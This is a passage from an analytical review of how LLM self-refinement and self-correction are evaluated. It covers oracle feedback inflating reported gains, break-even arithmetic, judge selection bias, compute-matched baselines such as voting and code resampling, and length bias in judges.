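| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
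| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy is higher than that of the first answers in every result with an oracle and in none without one. Some of the differences amount to only a few questions. GPT-4's two-point gain on GSM8K is four questions out of 200, and its later loss of 6.5 points is 13 questions.

The drop in GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA is far too large for that. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round, so the model must have changed almost half of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected any wrong answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

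The wording of the request probably mattered too. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 experiments mostly used the original papers' prompts, and the RCI prompt includes an instruction to find problems with the answer. That instruction is always appropriate with an oracle, because the loop continues only after a wrong answer, but without an oracle it is misleading for the three quarters of answers that are right. The drop to 38.1% may therefore be partly due to the model following the instruction.

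Huang and colleagues checked for this with three more neutrally worded prompts, but report the comparison only for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, on 200 questions per benchmark. The best prompt for GPT-4-Turbo asked it to verify its answer and explain. After two rounds, its accuracy was 91.0% on GSM8K and 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, down from 91.5% and 84.0% for its first answers. Each drop amounts to one question, so it is reasonable to conclude that revision made no difference.

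Llama-2 lost accuracy with all three prompts. On GSM8K, it fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. On CommonSenseQA, it fell from 64.0% to between 24.0% and 37.5% after the first round. The experiments show that the oracle produced the reported gains, but how much accuracy is lost without it varies widely with the model and the prompt.

### What blind guessing would score

On a multiple-choice question, even the information that an answer is wrong is valuable. CommonSenseQA has five options. Imagine replacing the revision step with a program that picks at random from the four remaining options, and then, if that guess is wrong too, from the last three. It would find the right answer half the time. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, two such guesses would raise accuracy to

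75.8 + 0.5 × 24.2 = 87.9%

GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with the oracle and two rounds of review, so the critique and rewriting added less than two points to what random guessing could have achieved under the same stopping rule.

Guessing among the options not yet rejected would have raised GPT-4's accuracy from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it actually reached. GPT-4 presumably repeated many of its wrong answers, which this kind of guessing avoids. StrategyQA is a more extreme case because its questions have yes-or-no answers. Flipping every rejected answer would score 100%, whereas RCI with labels scored 61.8%.

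Guessing doesn't explain the gains on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. The equivalent check for GSM8K would be to let the model solve the problem again from scratch, without a critique, under the same stopping rule. Any gain over that baseline could be evidence that the feedback helps, though the gain would still depend on the oracle.

### Checks that are available in real use

Outside information is legitimate if it would be available when a user asks a new question. For example, a programmer can supply unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. The loop can run the tests, return any error messages and stop when everything passes. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback. Kamoi and colleagues classify Reflexion's coding and game experiments as fair, but its HotpotQA experiment as an oracle system. RCI's loop for computer tasks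 also uses a realistic check, since it repeats until the model's command is in a format the computer can execute.

In their programming experiments, Shinn and colleagues were careful not to use the benchmark's own tests to decide when to stop. They point out that some earlier systems did use those tests and so cannot report their results as a single attempt. In Reflexion, the model writes up to six tests of its own, and the hidden benchmark tests only determine the final score.

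Real checks make mistakes, however. Let a be the share of right answers that a check sends back for revision, and b the share of wrong answers that it sends back. If revision works equally well on the answers that are sent back and those that are not, then

accuracy with a check = p(1 − a·h) + (1 − p)b·r

An oracle has a = 0 and b = 1, while revising everything makes both 1. With the earlier values of p, r and h, a check that sends back 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones gives an accuracy of about 77.3%. This is 2.3 points above the first drafts, a little under half the oracle's apparent gain. Even a mediocre check can make revision worthwhile, as long as it leaves most right answers alone.

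Reflexion's programming results show how much the quality of the check matters. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another Python set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. The tests also rejected correct programs, and 59% of the MBPP programs that failed them were right.

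Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4's first attempts solved 60% of the problems. The full method solved 68%, but reflection without tests solved only 52%. They explain that the model couldn't tell when a program was already correct, so it couldn't stop early and made harmful edits. This experiment measures the same p·h loss that the paper's HotpotQA results leave out. The experiment is small, and each 8-point difference amounts to four problems.

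Another option is to train a program, called a gate, to predict when revision will help. Zhang built gates that use information available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence. The training data included correct answers, but the gates had no access to them when deciding whether to revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. On another task, a gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B blocked every revision and left accuracy at 56.1%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to show that all the evaluation data were independent of the choices made in training.

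### Repairs and damage in newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 lets us calculate r and h for much newer models. Zhang reports them for open-weight models, including some reasoning models. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report how many answers changed in each direction as a share of all questions, which is easy to convert to r and h. The table's last column shows what the same revisions would have gained if an oracle had protected the right answers. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

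| Model | Task | p | r | h | Actual change | Change with an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | +25.5 | +28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | −1.1 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | +6.5 | +9.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | GSM8K | 92.5 | 27.3 | 2.5 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause (causal inference) | 64.2 | 26.5 | 3.4 | +7.3 | +9.5 |
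| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH (hard reasoning, multiple choice) | 84.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | +1.1 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, multiple choice) | 34.2 | 16.0 | 27.3 | +1.2 | +10.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, multiple choice) | 11.0 | 12.4 | 77.3 | +2.5 | +11.0 |

The smaller Llama model's large gain depended on its low initial accuracy of 17.4%. On a different task, the larger model corrected the same share of its wrong answers and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell because 89.3% of its first answers were already right.

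Phi-4-reasoning-plus narrowly misses the break-even point on GSM8K. Because 92.5% of its first answers were right, the share of wrong answers it repaired (r) had to be 12.3 times the share of right answers it spoiled (h), but it was 10.7 times. The model repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31. Zhang notes that about half of the first attempts and more than 500 of the second ran out of reasoning budget before finishing. Some of the repairs may have come from a second chance to finish the calculation.

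On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three quarters of its few right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose, because it also switched from a wrong option to the right one on 11% of all the questions. It answered only 2.5% of the questions correctly both times. That looks more like redrawing answers than finding errors. An oracle that stopped the model whenever its first answer was right would have made self-refinement appear to double its accuracy.

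Recent evidence is more favourable to unaided revision than Huang and colleagues' results. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in just under half of Zhang's full set of model and task combinations (39 of 82). Stav and colleagues found a gain on every benchmark when they pooled their five models. The gain was most consistent on SAT problems, where the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Proposed solutions to these problems are easy to check, and no model changed more than 2.1 correct answers per 100 questions to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones.

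Checking is much harder in a subject like materials science. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports that when five models without extended reasoning revised their answers, 233 answers improved and 342 got worse, a net loss of 2.1%. With an oracle to prevent revision of correct answers, the same revisions would have appeared as a gain of about 4.5%. In 69.6% of the answers that got worse, the main cause was a critique that found a nonexistent fault. Accuracy fell more on easy questions (2.6%) than on hard ones (1.1%), as the break-even condition predicts.

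Neither Zhang nor Stav and colleagues tested the strongest models of 2026. Those models start with more right answers on most benchmarks, so they would need a very low h to benefit.

### Keeping the draft with the highest score

A score can have a similar effect to an answer key in open-ended tasks, which don't have one. For example, four rounds of refinement produce five versions of a text, including the original, and a program can keep the one a judge scored highest. Each score reflects both the text's quality and the judge's error, so picking the highest score tends to pick a version that the judge happened to overrate.

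Suppose all five versions are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest of the five scores will average about 1.16σ above the true quality, while the first draft's score has an average error of zero. Refinement therefore appears to gain 1.16σ even though no version is better than the first. If the judge is typically off by about a point on a ten-point scale, the apparent gain is more than a point. With two versions the apparent gain is 0.56σ, and with three it is 0.85σ.

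Rewrites usually share a lot of wording, so a judge that overrates one version will often overrate the next. If the judge's errors on different versions have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.82σ, which is still substantial.

Real drafts do differ in quality, so choosing among them can also bring a real benefit. If true quality varies between versions with standard deviation τ, with no trend from one round to the next, the real part of the measured gain is

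τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When quality varies as much as the judge's errors do, half of the measured gain is real. The simplest way to find the real part is to score the chosen version again and use only the new score. The new score's errors must be independent of the first score's errors. A model judge run twice on the same text at its most predictable setting may repeat its first mistake, and a different judge or a group of people would then be a better check.

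Stopping at a target score causes the same problem. If a judge's errors give each of five equally good versions an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67%, compared with 20% for the first draft alone.

A subtler version of the error is to revise and rescore only the drafts that the judge first rated poorly. Some of those drafts are poor, but others scored low by chance and will tend to score higher the second time even if the revision doesn't improve them. In the extreme case where all drafts are equally good, the half with below-average scores will have an average error of about −0.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's error. Rescoring them after a revision that didn't improve them would bring the average error back to about zero, an apparent gain of 0.8σ. Drafts that scored too high by chance keep their scores because nobody rescores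 them. Rescoring some of the low-rated drafts unchanged would show how much of the rise comes from the second scoring alone.

This can also happen on questions with definite answers. Exact-match grading on HotpotQA marks an answer wrong if it is phrased differently from the expected one. An agent that retries only its failures gets more chances to produce the accepted phrasing and never revises an answer that already matched. Some of Reflexion's gains could have come from this, though Shinn and colleagues don't report how many of the corrected answers differed only in wording.

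### Choosing the number of rounds on the test questions

Correct answers can also influence a result before the reported run begins, if researchers try several numbers of rounds on the test questions and then report the best. Every question then gets the same number of rounds, but the researchers have used the answer key to choose that number.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report figures in *Refining Over Resampling* showing how much this choice can matter. Their method samples several solutions to a mathematics problem, refines each over several rounds and takes a majority vote. They justify using eight solutions and four rounds with results on AMC23, a set of competition problems that is also one of their five headline benchmarks.

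With eight solutions, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25.0% after two rounds, 27.5% after three, 32.5% after four and 27.5% after five. The best rival method scored 25.0%, so the advantage is 7.5 points after four rounds but zero after two. The scores mostly move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a test of 40 questions, so a 7.5-point advantage would be three questions.

Bilal and colleagues report Ministral-8B's score with four rounds, 42.5%, even though it scored 45.0% with two, so they don't seem to have chosen four to flatter every result. The choice also couldn't explain their largest gain, on the much larger MATH500, from 29.6% for the best rival to 58.0%. But on a benchmark as small as AMC23, picking the best of four settings can produce a gain of several points by luck.

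Kim and colleagues did something similar with RCI, setting the maximum number of loops in one step to three because that worked best on MiniWoB++, the benchmark of computer tasks they were reporting. They also dropped a step of the method for one task after seeing that the step led to irrelevant actions. Such decisions are normal while developing a system, and researchers can easily avoid the harm by making them on separate questions and then running the test once. Reporting the result for every round, as Huang and colleagues did, also helps because readers can see whether the gain depends on stopping at a particular round.

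## Comparing refinement with other uses of the same compute

The compute for the nine calls of a full Self-Refine run could instead be used to generate several fresh drafts and keep the best one. If that draft is just as good, there is little reason to run the refinement loop, however much it improves on its own first draft. Deciding whether the loop is worth running therefore requires a compute-matched baseline, meaning another method given the same amount of inference compute.

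### Voting and selection

Self-consistency samples several independent answers and picks the most common one. It works because correct answers agree with each other, while mistakes tend to scatter. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different numbers. With enough samples, the right answer will almost always win the vote, even though most answers are wrong. But if one particular mistake makes up 50% of the model's answers, extra samples only make that mistake more certain to win. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right.

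In best-of-n, where a selector picks the winner, suppose that each answer to a question has a chance q of being good. The chance that at least one of n answers is good is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each answer has a probability q = 0.3 of being correct, seven independent answers give a 91.8% chance that at least one is correct. A perfect selector would always choose a correct answer when there is one, but a real selector will sometimes miss it. More samples also can't help with a question that the model never gets right.

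Neither method requires the model to find a fault in its own work. Refinement may have its own advantage, since a later attempt can build on whatever the earlier one got right. But it can also repeat the earlier attempt's mistakes, which a fresh sample might avoid.

### Debate compared with voting

Huang and colleagues tested this trade-off on multi-agent debate, a method related to self-refinement. In debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Du and colleagues, who proposed the method, had reported large gains on reasoning tasks. However, they had used only 100 questions and had compared debate among three copies with a vote among three answers, although the debaters write more than three answers in total.

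Huang and colleagues reran the debate on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using the same prompts and three copies of a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo over two rounds. Each copy writes one answer at the start and another in each round. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers written per question | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 (one round) | 85.3 |
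| 9 | 83.0 (two rounds) | 88.2 |

Debate looks slightly better than the three-answer vote, but it scores lower than a vote with the same number of answers, by 2.1 points at six answers and 5.2 points at nine. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, so the difference at six answers is within it and the difference at nine is clearly outside it. The second round of debate did not improve accuracy, while three more independent answers raised the vote's accuracy by 2.9 points.

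Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better understood as another way of reaching agreement among several answers than as a form of correction. The copies of the model may influence each other towards a shared answer, which would make their answers less independent as evidence. The result shows that having more answers is enough to explain the original gain, but it covers only one old model on one benchmark, so debate could still help elsewhere.

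The same paper's self-correction results look even worse when compared with voting that uses the same number of calls. One round of unaided revision takes three calls and left GPT-3.5 at 75.1% on GSM8K, slightly below the accuracy of its first answers. A vote among three independent answers reached 82.5%. The two experiments used different versions of the model, but their single-answer accuracies were less than a point apart.

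### What counts as the same budget

Even this comparison wasn't exactly equal, because debaters have to read each other's answers, so debate processes more input than voting for the same number of answers written. Voting still did better, but if the results were closer, the winner could depend on whether input is counted.

Take a loop like Self-Refine's, with a task description of 500 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), drafts of 400 tokens and feedback of 200. It runs for four rounds, and each rewrite receives the full history. The loop writes one draft and then four pairs of feedback and rewrite:

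output = 400 + 4 × (200 + 400) = 2,800 tokens

Seven independent drafts also come to 2,800 tokens of output, but the loop reads far more. The first draft needs the 500-token task. Each feedback call needs the task and the latest draft, or 900 tokens. The rewrite calls need the task and everything written so far, so their input grows from 1,100 tokens to 1,700, 2,300 and 2,900:

input = 500 + 4 × 900 + (1,100 + 1,700 + 2,300 + 2,900) = 12,100 tokens

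The seven drafts need only 7 × 500 = 3,500 tokens. The table shows how many independent drafts the loop's budget would cover under different ways of counting compute. The money row assumes an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and expresses costs as multiples of the price of one input token.

| What is held equal | Loop | One draft | Drafts for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
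| Output tokens | 2,800 | 400 | 7 |
| Calls | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Money | 26,100 | 2,500 | 10.4 |
| All tokens | 14,900 | 900 | 16.6 |
| Delay | 2,800 tokens in sequence | 400 tokens | As many as can run at once |

Whether refinement beats voting on GSM8K can depend on how the budget is measured. A loop that used this much compute and scored 87% would beat a vote among six answers, which scored 85.3%, and probably a vote among seven, so it would win if the budget were output tokens. But the nine-answer vote scored 88.2% and would beat the loop if the budget were calls, and presumably if it were money or total tokens.

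Independent drafts have their largest advantage over refinement in speed. At 100 tokens a second, the refinement loop takes 28 seconds because each step has to wait for the previous one, while seven drafts written in parallel take four seconds. This difference may matter more than cost to someone waiting for a reply, but it hardly matters for a job that runs overnight.

This rough example leaves out instructions and worked examples, which add input to every call, and any discount a provider gives for text it has already processed. It also leaves out the compute needed to choose among the drafts, which should be included in the total for best-of-n. Counting votes takes almost no compute, but a model that reads the task and all seven drafts needs another 3,300 tokens of input.

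Early stopping can bias the comparison against refinement. In Self-Refine, ChatGPT's feedback identified no errors in most mathematics answers, so the loop would usually have ended after two calls. A nine-sample baseline would get far more compute than that. A fair baseline gets the average compute the loop actually used rather than its maximum.

### Repairing code or writing it again

Programming is a good place to compare the two approaches because tests can tell both methods when a program works. After a failure, the next call can either repair the program or write a new one. Let r be the chance that a repair passes and s the chance that a fresh program passes, with costs c_r and c_s. Repair is the better use of the next call, roughly speaking, if

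r / c_r > s / c_s

The model's average pass rate is a poor estimate of s, because the problems it fails are more likely to be hard. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. Nine tenths of its failures come from the hard half, so a second attempt after a failure succeeds only 18% of the time. A repair that works 25% of the time would beat a second attempt that uses the same compute, even though 25% is well below the average pass rate.

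*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repairing failed programs with sampling new ones. The repair system writes several programs and runs the tests. If they all fail, the model receives the error message for each, explains what went wrong and writes one or more repairs. The baseline uses the same total number of programs, all written from scratch. Both methods succeed on a problem if any of their programs passes the tests.

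On 300 problems from APPS, which ranges from beginners' exercises to competition tasks, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how the system divided its budget between initial programs and repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each had a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. The best division beat the baseline of fresh programs by 8%. These differences are relative, so a ratio of 1.05 means a pass rate of 52.5% when the baseline is 50%.

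GPT-3.5 gained only marginally from repair on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. On HumanEval it gained up to 3%, and the smaller Code Llama gained up to 10%. Olausson and colleagues attribute this pattern to the variety of starting points. Ten initial programs are more likely than two to include one that is nearly right, and repeated repairs of a program built on the wrong idea may never move far from that idea. This fits the case for sampling, but it also shows that some repair can be worth adding once there are enough samples.

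Measuring compute by the number of programs generated favors repair, because it ignores the tokens the model uses to write explanations. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the number of tokens the model wrote. The overall trends held, but repair looked somewhat less useful when the system finished working on one program before starting another, especially if the first programs already passed often. This count still excludes input tokens, and repair prompts are longer because they include the failed program and its error message.

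The error message can also give the model a test input and its expected output, which it doesn't have when it writes fresh samples. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of revising with the effect of this extra information. A third condition could separate them by putting the failed test, but not the failed code, into the prompt for a fresh program.

Olausson and colleagues found that the quality of the explanation limits how well a model can repair a program. They asked 16 people, mostly graduate students, to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in 7 of 80. Explanations from a stronger model also made weaker models' repairs beat fresh samples at every budget, but the budget counted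 only programs and left out the compute used to generate the explanations.

### A newer test of code repair

All of those models date from 2023. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran the comparison on newer models, using the 164 HumanEval problems. The repair system had up to five attempts and received the error message after each failure, while the baseline used five independent samples.

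| Model | Repair: solved (%) | Repair: tokens | Samples: solved (%) | Samples: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 195,000 | 79.9 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 112,000 | 90.9 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 155,000 | 86.0 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 102,000 | 92.7 | 223,000 |

Repair does better than the alternative with two models, equally well with one and worse with the smallest, and it uses fewer tokens with all four. Arimbur concludes that repair is always more token-efficient and becomes more competitive as models get stronger.

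However, the token figures mostly reflect a difference in stopping rules. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the sampling baseline wrote all five samples for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair made 236 calls and the baseline made 820. Both methods can run the tests, so the baseline could also have stopped at its first success and solved just as many problems. If its first samples passed about as often as repair's first attempts, it would have needed about 67,000 to 78,000 tokens for this model, compared with 112,000 for repair. By the same estimate, sampling would also have used fewer tokens than repair for the other three models. The estimate assumes that samples are about equally long on easy and hard problems, but the gaps are wide enough to allow for some error.

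The differences are also small, at four problems for Llama 3.3 70B and six for Scout. When Arimbur reran the 70B model with the same repair prompt, it solved 87.8% of the problems after two repairs, compared with 90.9% in the main run. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the model's 2.4-point lead over sampling. The temperature, which controls how random the output is, also differed between the methods, at zero for repair and 0.8 for sampling. Arimbur acknowledges this and says a fully controlled comparison would also need repair with random sampling.

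There seems to be better evidence that the value of a repair depends on the error. Across the seven models in the main experiment, repair fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, where the error message identifies the problem, but only about 45% of cases where the program ran and gave the wrong output. A system could therefore repair undefined-name errors and start again after wrong outputs, as Arimbur suggests for weaker models.

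### Choosing among open-ended texts

Self-consistency takes a majority vote, so it needs answers that can match exactly. Seven sampled emails will all differ, which makes best-of-n the natural baseline for this kind of writing. If the requirement is easy to check, a program can select the best draft. In constrained generation, for example, it can count the required words in each draft and keep the draft with the most. Selecting with the evaluation metric is acceptable in that case because a real user has the word list too.

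For most writing, the selector has to judge quality. It might be a model that scores each draft or compares drafts in pairs. A knockout among seven drafts takes six comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 21. Another option, used in machine translation, is to keep the draft most similar on average to the others. This is the closest thing to a vote, but it favours the typical draft, which may not suit a story or a joke.

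Evaluators must not use the same selector, whatever it is, both to pick a draft and to decide the final comparison. Suppose that seven drafts and one refined text are equally good, and a judge scores each once, with independent errors. The evaluator keeps the draft with the highest score and compares that score with the refined text's. The refined text wins only if its score is the highest of all eight, so its measured win rate is 12.5%, although a fair comparison would give 50%.

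The error can also favor refinement, if the judge guides or selects the refined versions but has no part in choosing the baseline. The simplest remedy is to use the same selector for both methods and then have a different judge, or a group of people, compare the two selected outputs. If the selector favors longer text, the final judge should not have the same bias.

Madaan and colleagues tested whether their gains from self-refinement came simply from generating more text. They had ChatGPT produce four outputs without feedback or refinement, then asked people whether the refined output was better than all four. They report that people preferred the refined output.

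Comparing the refined text with four drafts gives better evidence than comparing it with one, and it sets a demanding standard. If all five texts were equally good and the evaluators always chose one, the refined text would win only 20% of the time. The baseline also benefits because the evaluators in effect choose the best of the four drafts themselves, so there is no separate selector to make mistakes.

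But the loop can still generate more output than four samples. In the cost example, the samples contain 1,600 tokens and the loop's output contains 2,800. More importantly, all four samples come from the same drafting prompt, so drawing more of them will not reliably meet a requirement that appears only in the feedback prompt. The experiment therefore makes it less likely that extra samples explain the whole gain, but the loop still has the advantage of fuller instructions. A stronger baseline would draw seven or more samples from a prompt that includes the feedback criteria.

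### Two recent cases for refinement

Recent papers report the compute used by refinement more often than early ones did, but reporting it doesn't ensure that the baselines get the same amount. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* compares correction methods with a plain answer and with a single chain-of-thought answer. Its abstract describes chain-of-thought as competitive in both accuracy and efficiency. In its main table, which averages over models, chain-of-thought beat the plain answer on two of seven datasets and scored lower on the other five, including by 12.6 points on HumanEval. Chain-of-thought is therefore a weak baseline for judging the correction methods.

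The benchmark's token counts for 150 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, allow a closer comparison. The plain answer used 791 tokens on average and was right 68.5% of the time. Chain-of-thought used 1,804 tokens and scored 69.5%, and Chain-of-Verification used 2,019 tokens and scored 75.0%. Chain-of-Verification used only about 12% more tokens than chain-of-thought, so this is the closest comparison here to one at equal compute. Its lead of 5.5 points amounts to about eight problems, which could be chance.

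The same 2,019 tokens would produce about two and a half plain answers, so the obvious alternative to test is a vote among three, which would use about 2,370 tokens. However, the comparison includes no voting baseline. The benchmark ranks methods by accuracy divided by the product of tokens and calls, which puts the plain answer first. By this measure, a method with half the accuracy would score twice as high if its product of tokens and calls were a quarter as large. The ratio doesn't show which method gives the best answers for a fixed amount of compute.

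The benchmark's averages for Self-Refine also call for caution because they are hard to reconcile with its results for individual models. The averages show gains over the plain answer on all six datasets tested, by up to 22 points, but in the individual results Self-Refine mostly scored below the baseline.

Bilal and colleagues make a more direct case for refinement. They argue that extra samples soon repeat what the model has already tried, so it's better to use the compute to improve existing samples. Their method refines eight solutions over four rounds and then takes a vote. For each of the four models they tested, its average score was 4.5 to 12.5 points higher than that of an ordinary vote among eight solutions. It was also 1.6 to 10.7 points higher than that of best-of-eight, which uses a separate reward model, trained to score answers, to select one of eight solutions.

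The two sides have the same number of starting solutions, but not the same budget. Each round takes three calls per solution, one to continue the reasoning, one to criticise it and one to correct it. The method therefore makes

8 × (1 + 4 × 3) = 104 calls

where the ordinary vote makes eight. Bilal and colleagues say plainly that this isn't a comparison at equal budget. They estimate compute as 2P(T_in + T_out) for each call, where P is the number of parameters in the model and T_in and T_out are the tokens it reads and writes. If eight samples cost eight times as much as one plain answer, their figures imply that refinement used between about 6 and 34 times as much compute as the vote, depending on the model.

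The reported accuracy gain per unit of extra compute is positive on average for every model and baseline, but this would be true of any method that gains accuracy by using more compute. The results don't show how much accuracy majority voting or best-of-n would have gained from the same extra compute.

One experiment comes a little closer to an equal budget. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, the tested version of refinement that uses the fewest calls starts with three solutions and refines them for two rounds, which takes 21 calls. Ministral-8B scored 25.0% with this version and 27.5% with an ordinary vote among eight solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 21% with refinement and 17.5% with the vote. Each difference is only one or two problems, so neither method is clearly better, even though refinement used more than twice as many calls.

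Their reasons for doubting the value of extra samples vary in strength. When they grouped solutions to the AIME 2024 competition by how similar their text was, the average number of groups rose only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32. This suggests that the samples take similar approaches, but voting depends on the answers, which can differ even when two solutions read alike.

Bilal and colleagues also argue that a model sometimes slips from its intended answer to another one, and that drawing more samples doesn't make any of them less likely to slip. This is true, but voting averages out slips that happen independently. If a model slips 20% of the time, its intended answer will still win nearly every vote among eight samples. Their argument is more convincing for questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, because a successful critique could correct that answer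 and voting can't.

The largest gain in the paper was on MATH500, where Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% with an ordinary vote to 58.0% with refinement. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique and kept the other steps, it still reached 55.6%, so over 90% of the gain came without explicit criticism. Perhaps further passes helped the small model finish its solutions or state its answers in a form the marking program could read. That would be a real benefit, but a longer output limit or a clearer answer format might provide it with much less compute.

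### Models that revise before they answer

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because a single response may already contain a draft, a check and a new attempt, so an outer refinement loop adds a second layer of revision. In *Beyond Output Critique*, one round of Self-Refine lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini from 73% to 70% on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems, and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 61%. The accuracy of GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, rose from 34% to 36%, but that of the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 30% to 25%.

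Self-Thought, the paper's own refinement loop, did better in the same experiments. It has the model write a structured description of the task before trying again, and it raised o3-mini to 78% and DeepSeek-R1 to 72%. So reasoning models can still gain from a second attempt. But these results only compare the second attempt with the first, and don't show whether the gain is larger than what the same tokens would have produced if used another way.

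When a model reasons before answering, its token count has to include the reasoning, which can be much longer than the visible answer. Arimbur's main token counts omit the reasoning for Google's models. By those counts, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the fewest tokens of the seven models for each percentage point gained from repair, at 9,500. Including the hidden reasoning raises its total from 162,000 tokens to about 994,000, or about 58,000 per point, the most of the seven. Gemini's reasoning also sometimes interfered with the program that extracted the code from its response, which lowered its starting score and accounts for part of its 17.1-point gain.

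Long reasoning makes the choice of measure less important. If every call in the earlier cost example also produced 4,000 tokens of hidden reasoning that later calls didn't take as input, the loop would equal 8.8 drafts in output tokens, 9.2 in money and 10.4 in total tokens. All three are close to nine, the number of calls.

Evaluations of a refinement loop around a reasoning model should compare it with longer reasoning as well as with several independent answers. Instead of nine calls with 4,000 tokens of reasoning each, the model could make one call with about 36,000, in which it could check and revise its work.

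## Judges that prefer longer and more polished text

Self-refinement can raise a score just by making text longer. Feedback mostly points out what is missing, so the model adds details, examples or qualifications and rarely cuts anything. If the judge favours longer text even when the extra words add nothing, the rewrite will win some comparisons it should have lost. Headings, bullet points and a confident tone can also raise the score without improving the content.

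In Madaan and colleagues' dialogue example, the feedback marked a reply down as uninformative and dull, and the easiest way to fix both problems is to say more. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) reports that in constrained generation, refined sentences often simply extend the earlier ones.

Length bias is a judge's preference for longer text beyond what the extra content deserves. A longer answer may well be better, so preferring one isn't necessarily bias.

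### How much refined text grows

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Recursive Thinking of LLMs*, report the average text length and score at each round. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to criticise and improve its own answers, then tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one it wrote itself. The last column shows the estimated win rate if both answers were equally long.

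| Answers | Average length (characters) | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first draft | 1,956 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Original model, refined by itself | 1,952 | 22.4 | 21.4 |
| Original model, refined by Qwen2.5-32B | 1,943 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, first draft | 1,925 | 21.1 | 22.1 |
| Fine-tuned model, round 1 | 2,234 | 25.7 | 22.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, round 2 | 2,457 | 27.2 | 22.6 |
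| Preference-trained model, first draft | 2,179 | 37.0 | 36.2 |
| Preference-trained model, round 1 | 2,562 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| Preference-trained model, round 2 | 2,963 | 50.8 | 35.5 |

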